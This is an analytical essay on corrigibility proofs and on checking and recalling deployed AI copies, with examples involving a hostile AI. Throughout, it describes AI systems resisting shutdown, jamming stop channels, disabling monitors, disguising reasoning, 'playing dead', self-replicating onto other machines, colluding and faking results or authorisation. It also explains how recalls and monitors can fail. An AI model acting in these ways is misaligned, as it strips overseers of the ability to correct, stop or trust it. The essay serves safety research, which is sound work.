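The separation does not remove the conflict altogether, because an agent might protect its disposition to accept correction the way Omohundro's robot protects its goal of playing chess. This would help if the hostile system urged a copy to ignore its controller. But if the company tried to fix a wrongly specified disposition, or to transfer authority over its copies to a government, the copies might treat the change as an attack. A firm disposition to obey whoever holds a certain key would also make that key more valuable to a thief.

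An agent also has to decide how much of its task to sacrifice to stay correctable, and Soares et al. found no satisfactory answer. An agent that gave no weight to staying correctable would build the helper worth 100 points. One that put correctability above everything else might spend all its time checking that it could still shut down. Most controllers would give up one point in 100 for a stop mechanism, but a hunter that gave up 60 might lose to the hostile system.

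The researcher Max Harms would avoid the trade-off by making corrigibility the agent's only goal. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms argued that other approaches treat corrigibility as a constraint on goals such as making the world good, which give an AI reasons to resist correction. A copy built his way would clean machines only because its controller wanted them clean, so it would not want a faster helper that nobody could stop. Harms acknowledged that essentially no one had tested the idea in practice.

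### Does corrigibility reinforce itself?

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in a 2017 post also called *Corrigibility*, argues that a long chain of copies can succeed even if agents don't copy the right disposition perfectly every time. Most agents prefer to build successors that share their own goals, so an error in the first agent's goals passes to the next and may grow. But a corrigible agent prefers successors that share its controller's preferences. Even if it has slightly misunderstood those preferences, it knows that the controller would want the misunderstanding fixed.

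Christiano therefore thinks that designers need only get close enough to corrigibility. He compares a succession of corrigible agents to people walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam, because after a small slip they slide back to the path instead of falling off.

A simple calculation shows how this might work. Suppose each generation halves the error it inherits and adds one new unit:

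e(next) = e/2 + 1.

Suppose a line of copies starts with no error, each generation adds 1 unit, and correction halves the error inherited from the previous generation. The error then never rises above 2 units. Without correction, it would reach 100 after 100 generations. But if an agent with more than 5 units of error no longer wants correction, a single shock of more than 3 units could push the line past that threshold, and the error would grow from there.

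Christiano's agent would also choose the right helper in the earlier example. It acts on what its controller currently prefers, and the controller would prefer the 99-point helper, which the controller could stop. Christiano sees such agents as an exception to Omohundro's argument, since their controllers have preferences about whether the agents protect their goals. Omohundro treated goals that refer to an agent's own goals as an oddity, but Christiano expects them to be typical of powerful AI.

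A copy's reason for obeying affects whether it will keep obeying. Christiano warns that if an agent accepts correction only because it shares its controller's long-term values and considers correction useful, a slight difference in those values could turn the two into adversaries. Two copies might accept every order in testing, one because its controller wants it to and the other because it has agreed with the orders so far. The second would be much more likely to resist if the controller recalled it before the hostile system was gone.

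Real corrigibility might also make it harder for copies to conspire. A commenter on Christiano's post observed that if people can override any promise an AI makes, no other AI can trust the promise more than it trusts those people. The hostile system would then have little reason to bargain with a hunter whose controller could cancel the deal. The commenter raised this as a drawback, because it could also keep AIs from cooperating in ways people would welcome.

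Jeremy Gillen disputes the picture of a ravine in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). Gillen compares an AI developer to a shipbuilder who can test a new design only on a lake. The tests would quickly reveal leaks and poor handling, which the builder could fix, but not whether the ship could survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. For that, the builder needs a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake, and Gillen thinks AI developers have no comparable theory of how their systems will change.

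An AI that wants correction can help only with the flaws it knows about. Gillen gives the example of an agent that behaves well by imagining what an overseer would say. If the agent becomes more sophisticated but the imagined overseer does not, the agent may learn to win every argument with it. The agent and its developers might both fail to foresee this. Training the agent on examples of the bad behaviour could stop the visible behaviour without removing its cause.

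Gillen accepts that testing and repair improve the odds somewhat, but considers this path almost certain to fail for highly capable AI. He bases that estimate on imagining designs and working out how they could pass every test and fail later, and he admits that this exercise can exaggerate the danger. Christiano calls his own argument informal and concedes that some small changes to an agent could destroy its corrigibility, and that a disposition learned in training may fail in unfamiliar situations.

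Copies sent against a hostile AI would meet such situations almost immediately. The hostile AI could search for whatever makes one copy stop deferring to its controller, and then try it on all the others.

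## Can an agent be designed so that all its copies accept correction?

The hostile AI could not find a situation that makes a copy stop deferring if no such situation existed. Since 2019, three researchers have proposed agents that would defer in every situation, and have tried to prove that these agents would pass this property on to every agent descended from them, which is called recursive corrigibility. All three proofs are about idealised agents that maximise a score. They differ most in their assumptions about how one agent creates another.

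### A car factory with a stop button

Holtman begins with a simulated car factory. The agent in charge earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After a while, people decide that petrol cars do harm and press a button, after which the agent loses 2 points for each petrol car. The agent can delay the press by building slightly fewer cars and lobbying instead. In the simulations, it lobbied whenever it had any power to do so.

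The remedy is a one-off payment when someone presses the button, much like the compensation that Soares et al. studied. Let V_N be the points the agent would expect if nobody had pressed, and V_S the points it can expect under the new rules. The payment is

f = V_N − V_S.

This again leaves the agent with nothing to gain by delaying the press, and in the simulations the lobbying stopped.

Soares et al. treat the agent's goal as fixed and outside the world. Holtman instead stores the goal inside the simulated world, where the agent could overwrite it. In this design, the agent has a reason to preserve its stopping behaviour because the payment deducts what an agent that stopped properly would earn after the button is pressed. A successor that stopped badly would earn less than the deduction, so the agent would lose points by building it.

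Making sub-agents accept correction requires an extra rule. Suppose the agent can build a second petrol line, run by a sub-agent, and a line that obeys stop orders costs the same as one that doesn't. The compensation alone leaves the agent indifferent between the two. Holtman therefore subtracts 10,000 points whenever the factory could be expected to earn fewer than 5 points under the new rules. After a button press, the main line can earn 10 points per step from electric cars, but a second line that ignores stop orders would lose 20 by building petrol cars. The factory's net loss of 10 points per step would trigger the penalty, so the agent builds the line that obeys stop orders.

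The rule doesn't cover helpers whose work the new rules don't count as harmful. For example, a sub-agent that builds only petrol engines does no harm by those rules after the button is pressed, so the agent has no reason to make it stoppable. Holtman expects an advanced agent to prefer stoppable helpers anyway, because it can't be sure what it will need them for later. That is plausible, but it gives the agent a reason to keep control of its helpers itself, not to give people control. If a hunter's helper took orders only from the hunter, nobody could stop the helper once the hostile system had deleted the hunter.

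The proof also requires the rest of the world to react the same way whichever goal the agent has. Otherwise, the agent could build a device that sabotages any agent with only the after-press goal. The device would never go off, because the real agent has a combined goal, but it would lower the calculated V_S and so increase the compensation. Holtman found this flaw while trying to complete the proof and gives a revised design that avoids it.

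The agent must also always have a best action that leaves its goal intact, a condition that is harder to meet in a war. Holtman gives two examples of how this can fail. An Unstoppable Weasel chews through the agent's wiring whatever the agent does, and a Bribal Cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes the payment rule. In simulation, the agent refused 4 cars but accepted 6.

Penalising the agent 10,000 points for any change to its goal raised the Cat's price to 5,006 cars, but a large penalty makes the agent easier to blackmail. If an attacker demanded two petrol cars, worth 4 points, and threatened to rewrite the goal otherwise, the agent would do better to hand them over even if it thought the threat had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real.

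### The off-switch game

Nayebi builds on the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. In the game, an assistant considering an action can act at once and bypass its off switch, wait for a human to approve or refuse, or switch itself off. Suppose the action has a 60% chance of gaining 10 points and a 40% chance of losing 10, and only the human knows which will happen. Acting at once gains 2 points on average, and switching off gains 0. Waiting gains 6 on average, because the human will block the action if it is bad.

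This reason for waiting depends on what each side knows. Garber and colleagues showed that giving the human more information can sometimes make the assistant less willing to wait. Nayebi therefore makes waiting valuable in itself, as the first of five ranked values:

1. Wait for the human's approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions that permanently close off options.
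5. Do the task.

The assistant multiplies its score on each of these values by a weight and adds up the results. The weights must be far enough apart that success on the task can't make up for failing to wait. For example, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet the paper's conditions if the task score lies between −1 and 1. Waiting scores 1 on the first value, and acting at once scores −1. The lowest total for an assistant that waits is 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, which it gets if it also lies, has the largest possible side effects and fails at the task. The highest total for one that acts at once is −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, so waiting always scores higher.

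Nayebi proves that in a single round, every optimal assistant waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and keeps its side effects to a minimum. The result is exact, without even a small chance that an optimal assistant fails to do these things. It does not guarantee a good outcome, because a corrigible assistant will still carry out a harmful action if a careless human approves it.

The design would also be slow, because each copy would ask before every action. Seventeen reviewers could handle one request an hour from each of the company's 500 copies, but the company would need far more reviewers for this design.

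### How the guarantee weakens over a long job

In the version with many rounds, an agent can create others through a "spawn" action, which Nayebi defines so that every new agent inherits the five values. The theorem therefore assumes inheritance and doesn't show that an agent would choose to pass the values on. That assumption is reasonable if the company controls the only program that can start new copies, but less so if a copy can write its own helper on a machine that the hostile system partly controls.

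Real agents also learn their values imperfectly and plan imperfectly. Over a job of T rounds, the chance that an agent ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible is at most

ε × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹).

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the value the agent gives to a point in the next round compared with a point now. C gets smaller as the designer moves the weights further apart. The error term is

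ε = ε_plan + 4ε_learn/(1 − γ),

where ε_plan measures how far the agent's plan falls short of the best one, and ε_learn is the largest error in its learned values. If both are zero, the agent never fails.

Otherwise the bound grows exponentially with the length of the job. Points in late rounds add very little to the agent's total, so it can misbehave then and still count as a nearly perfect planner. Suppose γ is 0.5 and ε × C is one in a million. The bound is 0.1% for a job of 10 rounds, but it exceeds 100% for 20 rounds and so provides no guarantee. With γ at 0.9 and the same ε × C, the bound would stay below 100% for 110 rounds. Some of OpenAI's agents in July had enough computing budget to run for days. The true failure rate could be far below the bound, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

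The proof also requires that an agent can't gain more from later rounds than it loses by misbehaving now. Nayebi says that unless the designer caps the rewards, this is possible only if γ is below one third at best. The paper's own formulas imply a stricter limit. The safety margin for the fourth value must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of all the weights, but it is smaller than that value's own weight, w. Since the weights add up to more than 4w, γ must be below one ninth. Such an agent would value a point two rounds away at about 1% of a point now, so it could hardly plan a hunt.

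### Predicting what a hacked copy will do

A copy fighting a hostile AI might soon lose its five values. Nayebi's proof that no general procedure can check every hacked agent for safety relies on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can always tell whether a program will ever finish. For any program P, one can build an agent that runs P, does something catastrophic if P finishes, and otherwise does nothing. A procedure that could always tell whether such an agent was safe could therefore also tell whether any program ever finishes.

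The theorem rules out only a method that works for every agent over unlimited time. A controller may still be able to check a particular copy, especially for a limited number of steps. Nayebi proposes running the agent many times in simulation and counting how often it breaks the rules.

But the test in the proof is too lenient for this purpose. The paper defines a safe agent as one with no chance of breaking the rules within the limit, but the test passes any agent that seems to break them in fewer than a quarter of its runs. An agent that misbehaved in one run out of ten would normally pass, and about 50 of the company's 500 copies would then misbehave. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. It would also need a realistic simulation of the hostile AI.

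### Acting as if it could refuse

In the most recent of the three designs, the agent has a free way to refuse correction, so it has no need to find a costly one, and then earns slightly more for not using it. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls any change to the agent's goal an update, and counts shutdown as one. The controller sends updates through designated channels. Whenever the agent acts, it also chooses whether to accept any update that arrives in the meantime. Its reward is

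R(s, aᵢ) = Q(s, a₀) + δ × I(i = 1).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- s is the agent's current situation.
- a is an ordinary action, such as cleaning a machine.
- i is 1 if the agent accepts updates while it acts, and 0 if it refuses them.
- aᵢ is the action together with that choice, so a₀ means taking action a and refusing updates.
- Q(s, a₀) is the total future reward the agent would expect under its original goal if it took action a, refused updates and kept pursuing that goal.
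- δ is a small positive bonus.
- I(i = 1) is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it refuses.

The agent considers only the reward for its present choice. It can still plan ahead, because Q already includes the long-term consequences.

Suppose a copy can clean a machine immediately or first jam the channel that carries stop orders. Cleaning the machine is worth 10 points, but there is a 50% chance that a stop order will arrive before the copy finishes. Jamming the channel takes time, which reduces the value of cleaning to 8 points. The bonus is 1 point.

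| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Clean at once, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Clean at once, accept updates | 5 | 11 |
| Jam the channel first, refuse updates | 8 | 8 |
| Jam the channel first, accept updates | 8 | 9 |

With its original goal, the copy cleans the machine and refuses to stop. If the controller removed the option to refuse, the copy would jam the channel, because 8 is more than 5. With the transformed goal, it cleans the machine and accepts the stop order.

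Any positive bonus gives the same result, whereas in the earlier example based on Soares et al., the reward for shutting down had to be between 90 and 100 points. The copy also has no reason to provoke a stop order, because it earns the bonus for being willing to accept one, whether or not one arrives.

Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't include keeping the goal unchanged. Until the first update arrives, the agent performs as well as it would have with its original goal. The agent also lets the controller interrupt an action partway through.

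The method discourages blocking the channel only if blocking it has some downside for the copy, as Hudson acknowledges. In a fight, blocking it might even help. Suppose cutting a cable would trap the hostile program but also cut off the controller, and would raise the value of the job from 10 points to 12. The copy would cut the cable, even though it would still accept any order that reached it.

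### A list of forbidden helpers

To make the property recursive, Hudson extends the free refusal to every agent that the first one creates, and to their descendants. A helper that accepts stop orders is then worth no less to the agent than one that doesn't, other things being equal. Hudson also adds a penalty:

R_P(s, a) = Q(s, a) − δ_P × I(a ∈ A).

Here Q(s, a) is the reward the agent expects from action a under its original goal. A is a list of all actions that would create an agent without recursive corrigibility, and I(a ∈ A) is 1 if a is on the list and 0 otherwise. The penalty δ_P is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest possible values of Q. The designer then applies the same transformation as before, using R_P as the original reward.

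In the earlier example, a helper with a stop mechanism was worth 99 points and one without was worth 100. If all values lie between 0 and 100, a penalty of 101 reduces the second helper's value to −1, so the agent builds the one with the stop mechanism. Hudson proves that the resulting agent is recursively corrigible and loses no performance while no updates arrive. But he measures performance against the penalised goal, which leaves out the point lost by choosing the slower helper.

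The result depends on the list being complete. Hudson doesn't try to fully define creating an agent, and suggests that for now the list could cover training a neural network on an incorrigible goal. Today's agents have easier methods that involve no training. They can start another instance, write a script that runs by itself, or recruit other agents through a message board, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

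Soares et al. warned that an agent would look for whatever a penalty failed to cover, and a short list would leave a lot uncovered. But if the list included every script, a hunter could hardly work.

### Testing the transformation

Hudson first tested the idea on small simulated grids. To reach a goal, an agent had to cross two tiles, each with a 90% chance of shutting it down. One tile stood for an authorised stop order and the other for an unauthorised one. The agent could press a button to disable either tile, and the right behaviour was to disable only the unauthorised one. A hunter would need the same ability, because it has to obey its controller's stop order but resist the hostile system's attempts to switch it off.

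With both tiles active, agents trained with the transformation accepted the authorised shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs, about as often as the tile ordered it. Ordinary agents accepted it in 6%, and a large reward for shutting down raised this only to 9%. Agents that had no option to refuse disabled the authorised tile in about 63% of runs, much like the copy that jams its stop channel. In a separate fruit-picking test, the transformed agents accepted 95% to 98% of updates that changed which fruit they should pick.

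The test on language models is less convincing. Hudson gave three models coding problems that nobody could pass honestly and told them to cheat. A monitor would read their reasoning and block the code if it detected cheating. When the models could switch off the monitor, they did so 73% of the time with an ordinary goal, but 1% with a prompt based on the transformation. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to almost zero.

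But the prompt told the models to act as if they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor". The models may simply have followed that instruction, and Hudson did not compare this prompt with a plain request to leave the monitor alone. The experiments also did not test recursive corrigibility, because none of them let an agent create another agent.

### A hunter about to lose its machine

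Suppose one of the company's copies is working on machine 12. The hostile system has cut the connection to the company and will take over that machine within a minute. The copy can start a full copy of itself, with a stop mechanism, on machine 13 in 50 seconds. It could also start a small scanning program with no stop mechanism in five seconds.

| Design | What the copy does | Why a new agent would stop | Which helpers escape |
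|---|---|---|---|
| Holtman | Starts whichever scores better | An unstoppable agent would cause a loss after a stop order | Those whose work doesn't count as a loss |
| Nayebi | Asks for approval and waits | The spawn action passes on the five values | Those that the copy starts in some other way |
| Hudson | Starts the full copy, if the scanner is on the list | The penalty outweighs any gain in speed | Those missing from the list |

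A copy built to Nayebi's design would lose the machine, because approval could not arrive in time. The company might accept losing one machine, but a hostile system that learned of the approval rule could cut every copy's connection before attacking it. A copy built to Holtman's design could act without asking, but it might start the scanner, since a program that only scans may not count as harmful after a stop order.

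Hudson's design suits a hunter best, because the copy can act on its own and still tell its controller's orders from an attack. A company could make the list easier to write by allowing only one program to start new agents, having that program install the stop mechanism, and forbidding every other method. It could enforce this in its own data centre, but not on machine 13 if the hostile system was already there.

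None of the designs guarantees anything about a copy after someone else has rewritten its goal, because the theorems cover only what an agent chooses to do. Holtman discusses the problem most directly and suggests rewarding an agent for raising the alarm when it expects to lose its goal. In the simulations, an agent that foresaw such a change prepared for it, so that its altered successor would still serve the original goal as well as possible. Holtman finds this behavior encouraging but leaves open whether a clever attacker could exploit it.

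### Does a controller need this much?

Thorstad thinks researchers often define the shutdown problem too broadly. Many people respond to warnings about AI by saying that someone could switch a dangerous system off. To rebut them, one would have to show that it is hard to build a competent agent that accepts shutdown when its actions are about to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, not just that some agents resist shutdown in some situations. Thorstad also drops the usual requirement that an agent never cause its own shutdown, since an agent about to do terrible harm should invite a stop order.

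Some of the formal arguments look weaker when applied to this narrower problem. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar showed that an agent in an unfamiliar situation will probably avoid shutdown, but they assumed that every goal consistent with its training was equally likely. Thorstad replies that a person who has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Likewise, a model that has learned to honour stop requests will probably honour them in new situations. This is a good answer when the new situations arise by chance, but it is less reassuring when a hostile AI designs them to find the exceptions.

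The narrower problem also leaves out much of what a company with 500 copies needs. The company would want a copy to stop before deleting a hospital's records, a harm far short of extinction. Thorstad also sets aside the question of what an agent builds, so the argument is no reason to worry less about helpers.

Thorstad's warning about a "safety tax", the performance lost to a safety measure, matters more for hunters. The example is a method by Elliott Thornley and colleagues that trains agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In a grid game, an agent can press a button for extra moves and use them to collect more coins. An agent trained this way presses the button only about half the time, no matter how many coins it misses by not pressing it. A hunter with the same indifference might not try to escape when the hostile system tried to delete it.

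### Can the proofs cover language models?

All three designs start from a goal that someone can write down as a formula. A language model has no such formula, only weights shaped by training, so a designer can't add Holtman's extra term or Hudson's bonus to its goal. The designer can only change the training and hope that the model learns the intended goal.

Nayebi suggests doing this with current models by training them on a separate score for each of the five values. For example, a company could measure deference by how likely the model is to produce a stop signal, and truthfulness by checking the model's statements against reliable sources. But the theorem requires the learned scores to be nearly right in every possible history. A low average error isn't enough, because a hostile AI would look for the histories where the error was largest. Nayebi also says that existing measures of truthfulness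 and side effects work for chats of about 4,000 tokens, but that agents working for hours would need richer training data.

Hudson argues that training on the transformed reward should help even if the model doesn't pursue a goal in any strict sense, because accepting an update always earns more reward than refusing it. The grid experiments support this for very small networks, but they can't rule out that a large model would learn to accept updates only when it expected a reward for doing so.

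Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) take a different approach that doesn't require a written goal. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, they treat a language model as a fixed rule that turns text into the next piece of text. They ask whether a model that reliably shuts down in one setting will also do so in a similar one, and prove a limit on how fast its chance of shutting down can fall as the setting changes. A company could in principle use this limit to extend its test results to similar conditions.

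Gunter and colleagues also describe a sudden safety failure they call "playing dead", which applies to agents that pursue a known goal almost perfectly. The agent enters a state that closely resembles shutdown but can later leave it. Even a tiny change in the setting can make this possible. For example, a copy could schedule a restart for the following week and then end its main program, and the company's records would show that it had stopped.

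The company could define shutdown so that a copy counts as shut down only if it has left no sub-agents running elsewhere. Gunter and colleagues mention such a definition, but warn that the creation of sub-agents may be hard to measure in practice. Their limit for language models is also most useful when the text a model reads in deployment is close to what it read in testing, and a hostile AI that can write to a copy's context can make the deployment text arbitrarily different.

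## How can copies already at work be checked and recalled?

Nobody can yet prove that a language model will accept correction, so a controller has to check its copies while they work and be able to recall them. Suppose it orders 10,000 copies to stop and the order works on 99.9% of them. Ten keep running. If those ten can copy themselves and double in number every day, then after ten days there will be

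10 × 2^10 = 10,240,

which is more than before the recall.

A more reliable recall helps less than one might expect. If the order worked on 99.99% of the copies, only one would be left, but its descendants would reach the same number about three days later. For a 95% chance of stopping every copy, the order would need a 99.9995% chance of stopping each one.

It matters much more whether the copies can replicate and whether they expire. In the table, each copy that can replicate starts one new copy a day.

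| The ten missed copies | Copies after ten days |
|---|---|
| Can replicate and never expire | 10,240 |
| Can replicate, and each expires three days after it starts | 5,040 |
| Can replicate, but all expire three days after the recall | 0 |
| Cannot replicate and never expire | 10 |
| Cannot replicate and expire after three days | 0 |

A three-day lifetime that restarts with each new copy only halves the total, because every copy starts three others before it stops. A shared expiry date works far better, because the ten copies become 80 and then all stop, provided they pass the date on unchanged. Welchia had such a date, but its author set it more than four months ahead.

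The controller can also repeat the recall. If the first order missed the ten copies by chance, a second has a 99% chance of stopping them all. But it may have missed them for a reason, such as a broken connection or a fault that makes them ignore the order, and then the second will probably miss them too. Somebody has to find the machines and disconnect them. Suppose the copies double every d days, and this work alone would halve their number every h days. After t days, the ten copies become

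10 × 2^(t/d − t/h),

which shrinks only if h is smaller than d. According to the Russian-language article *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), internet providers cleared 92% of infections by Mirai, a program that took over household devices, within 14 days by isolating infected networks. That is equivalent to halving the number about every 3.8 days, which would be too slow against copies that double daily.

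### How well can AI systems copy themselves?

In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks covering the steps of replication, from obtaining computing power to keeping a copy running. The models managed many of the steps but posed no credible threat. Newer models can complete the whole sequence under test conditions.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, told models to break into another computer and set up a working AI there. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time, and Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded 6% of the time. Both were copying the weights of Qwen3.5, an openly available model, because they had no access to their own. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied its own weights in 33% of runs. In a separate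 trial, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt.

The targets were easy because each had one simple weakness and no further defences, and the researchers told the agent where to find it. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes to every new victim would be conspicuous on a company's network. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes the same problem as a trade-off between stealth and speed, which favours defenders.

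An AI-driven worm can keep spreading even when individual attacks fail. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), researchers released one into an isolated network and found that its attacks often failed, but other replicas kept trying until one worked. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in 15 experiments of seven days each, the worm reached an average of 20.4 of the network's 33 computers and produced up to seven generations of copies. The researchers had deliberately made the network vulnerable. Isolating computers, cancelling stolen credentials and fixing the weaknesses would still have cut off the worm's routes.

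In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at cheap household devices instead. In a simplified test without the hacking step, the open model GLM-5.2 spread a smaller model to all eight machines on a test network in four of five runs. It reached seven in the other run, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*. Zhou and Freeman projected that models with 30 billion weights or fewer would be as capable as GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that they did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres.

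Zhou and Freeman expect copies on household devices to take days to double. On servers with powerful chips, the agents that Air and colleagues tested took 30 to 60 minutes to make each copy. Daily doubling falls between these two estimates. If copies doubled every hour, ten missed copies would become 10,240 in ten hours, provided they could find enough suitable machines to break into. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main obstacle today.

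The number of copies a recall misses is also a poor measure of the danger, because some copies have far more computing power than others. Zhou and Freeman ran one model across 15 television boxes, which together produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. They calculated that two million such devices could run about 133,000 copies, with the combined computing power of only 40 data-centre chips. By that estimate, 10,240 copies would have the power of about three chips. Ten missed copies inside a large data centre could be much more dangerous.

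Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more likely in a place already set up to run powerful models, according to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*. Elsewhere, a copy usually has to pay for servers and sometimes prove its identity. The controller's own data centre is therefore one of the first places to check after a recall.

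A controller can make replication harder by keeping the weights in a protected part of its data centre and having the copies work on distant machines over the network. It could then stop every copy by shutting down the computers in the data centre, but the hostile system could also stop them by cutting the connection. A copy without access to its own weights could also set up a different model to continue its work. In some of the tests by Air and colleagues, agents chose to download the Qwen weights from Hugging Face, although nobody had suggested it.

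A controller also can't count on its copies to refuse to replicate. Qwen3.5 refused in 62% of runs against the first target, none against the second and 78% against the third. All these tests measured whether models could replicate when told to, not whether they would do so unprompted. Air and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations by late 2025.

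### Matching the measure to the drift

Controllers can reduce the number of copies that need recalling by catching or preventing drift earlier. No single measure deals with every kind.

| Measure | What it addresses | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights with the original | Retraining and tampering | Changes in context, shared faults |
| Clearing memory | Goal drift, bad notes, planted messages | Changed weights, shared faults |
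| Fixed lifetimes | Drift that builds up over time | Faults present from the start |
| Authenticated instructions | False orders from an enemy or another copy | Drift that needs no order |
| A route for reporting to people | Straying that a loyal copy can see | Faults that keep every copy silent |
| Permission to stop | Cheating and trespass to finish a task | Changed values, capture |
| Different models | Shared faults, favouritism between copies | Bias that spreads through messages |

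Comparing weights is the easiest check. A program could read Qwen3.5's 119 gigabytes of weights in about a minute from a disk that delivers two gigabytes a second. But the controller can trust the result only on machines it controls, and it must either forbid the copies from retraining themselves or approve every change.

Copies that escape a recall might keep passing the check for many generations. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) studied small models that reproduced in several ways, including by copying and mutating their own weights. Selection lowered their mutation rates, and a language model, unlike any organism, can lower its own rate to zero. A zero rate may limit how far such models can evolve, but it would also let them pass on a fault unchanged. In another method, a large model would teach its offspring from its own output, but Hintze considers this infeasible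 for now.

Clearing memory does much more harm, because a copy loses what it has learned. In one of Zhou and Freeman's experiments, each generation of a small model left notes for the next about what had worked and what had failed. The model's success rate at getting an AI running on a new device rose from 45% to as much as 84%. A hunter that lost its notes every night might similarly fail more than half the time, while the hostile system kept learning. The controller could save only notes that a reviewer had approved, but in tests by Shao and colleagues, notes from ordinary programming work were enough to weaken an agent's constraints.

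Fixed lifetimes interrupt long jobs. If each copy runs for six hours, a three-day job takes 12 copies and 11 handovers. If every handover loses 2% of what the copies have learned about the network, about 80% will remain at the end. Passing on the full record would preserve more of that knowledge, but would also pass on any drift, as in the experiments by Menon and colleagues. An enemy that can block contact can also make the copies expire before they finish, as with the hourly renewals described earlier.

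### Orders, reports and other copies

Authenticated instructions would have helped in July, when some agents pretended to have authorisation, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. If copies act only on orders they can trace to their controller, neither another copy nor the hostile system can widen their task by sending a message.

Requiring a signed order delays the response. Suppose one copy discovers that the hostile program has moved to a group of machines that are not on any list. It can warn the other copies at once, but they have to wait for a signed order before following the program there. If the order takes half an hour and the program doubles every hour, the program will have spread to about 41% more machines by then.

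Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should similarly treat an approval relayed by another agent as a report that approval was given, not as the approval itself. An agent that followed this rule would not have taken another agent's GO as permission to resume its attack on Hugging Face.

Under the constitution, Claude should also treat the agents it works with, including copies of itself, much like colleagues, with reasonable good faith but also some caution. It should not help other AIs, including its copies, undermine human oversight. If the group is drifting towards something harmful or contrary to the wishes of the people in charge, Claude should refuse to go along and tell a human if it can.

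If training reliably instilled this rule, every copy would start with it, just as it would with a fault. But the constitution describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and Claude can behave differently, as groups of Claude agents did when they colluded over a private channel.

A copy also needs somewhere to send its report and a reason to think somebody will act on it. Some of the July agents thought they had nowhere to send one. Opening a channel is easy, but reading the reports takes more work. If each of 10,000 copies sent one false alarm a day and a person needed two minutes to dismiss it, the controller would need about 42 people working eight-hour shifts. Fewer reviewers could handle the reports if copies sent only serious ones, but a copy might misjudge what is serious.

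### Letting a copy give up

ITPro's list of lessons from July includes letting AI give up on impossible tasks. A controller can tell its copies that an honest report of failure is acceptable. If it trains or ranks them by score, it also has to score such reports as acceptable.

Suppose a copy gets 1 point for cleaning a machine and nothing for reporting that the machine can't be cleaned. If a faked result has a 20% chance of fooling the scorer, faking earns 0.2 points on average, more than an honest report. Awarding 0.3 points for an honest report would make honesty the better choice. But a copy that only maximized its score would then also give up on any machine it had less than a 30% chance of cleaning, including some the controller wants it to try.

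A capable enemy would make this worse by defending its machines just well enough to discourage the copies. The controller could send a second copy to try a sample of the abandoned machines, or reward a report only if it explained what the copy had tried. Both checks take time, but the controller is still better off with an admitted failure than a false report.

### The price of using different models

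Using several unrelated models limits the damage from a shared fault, but the models won't be equally good. In tests by Air and colleagues, Opus 4.6 set up a working AI in 29 of 40 runs (73%), counting refusals as failures, and GPT-5.4 did so in 12 of 82 (15%). A controller that split similar work equally between them would succeed about 44% of the time.

Refusals account for much of this gap, since GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its runs. A model that often refuses to break into computers makes a poor hunter but might make a good reviewer. The controller could use the strongest model for the hunt and a different one to check its work. This would reduce performance less than dividing the hunt would, but a single fault could still make all the hunters fail together. The controller would also need to test its stop order on each model separately, because an order that one model reliably obeys might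 confuse another.

### What OpenAI changed after July

In its incident report, OpenAI describes changes that address several of these problems, though it was still developing some of the changes. The closest to a recall is a tool that would let staff find and halt tests across the company by type of work, type of agent or task. In July, such a tool could have stopped every agent working on ExploitGym, whether or not it had used the message board.

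OpenAI also now expects staff responding to a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, staff had let a test continue after finding the agents' message board. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds. False alarms will therefore interrupt more legitimate work, which is a minor problem for a company running tests but a more serious one for a controller in the middle of a fight.

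The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so a pause could take about an hour. At the speeds Air and colleagues measured, one copy could become two to four in that time. In July, OpenAI took eight days to discover the break-in at Hugging Face. It now uses AI monitors to examine the reasoning and actions of more of its agents, and estimates that the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It made that estimate after learning what the agents had done, so the monitors may do less well against new behaviour.

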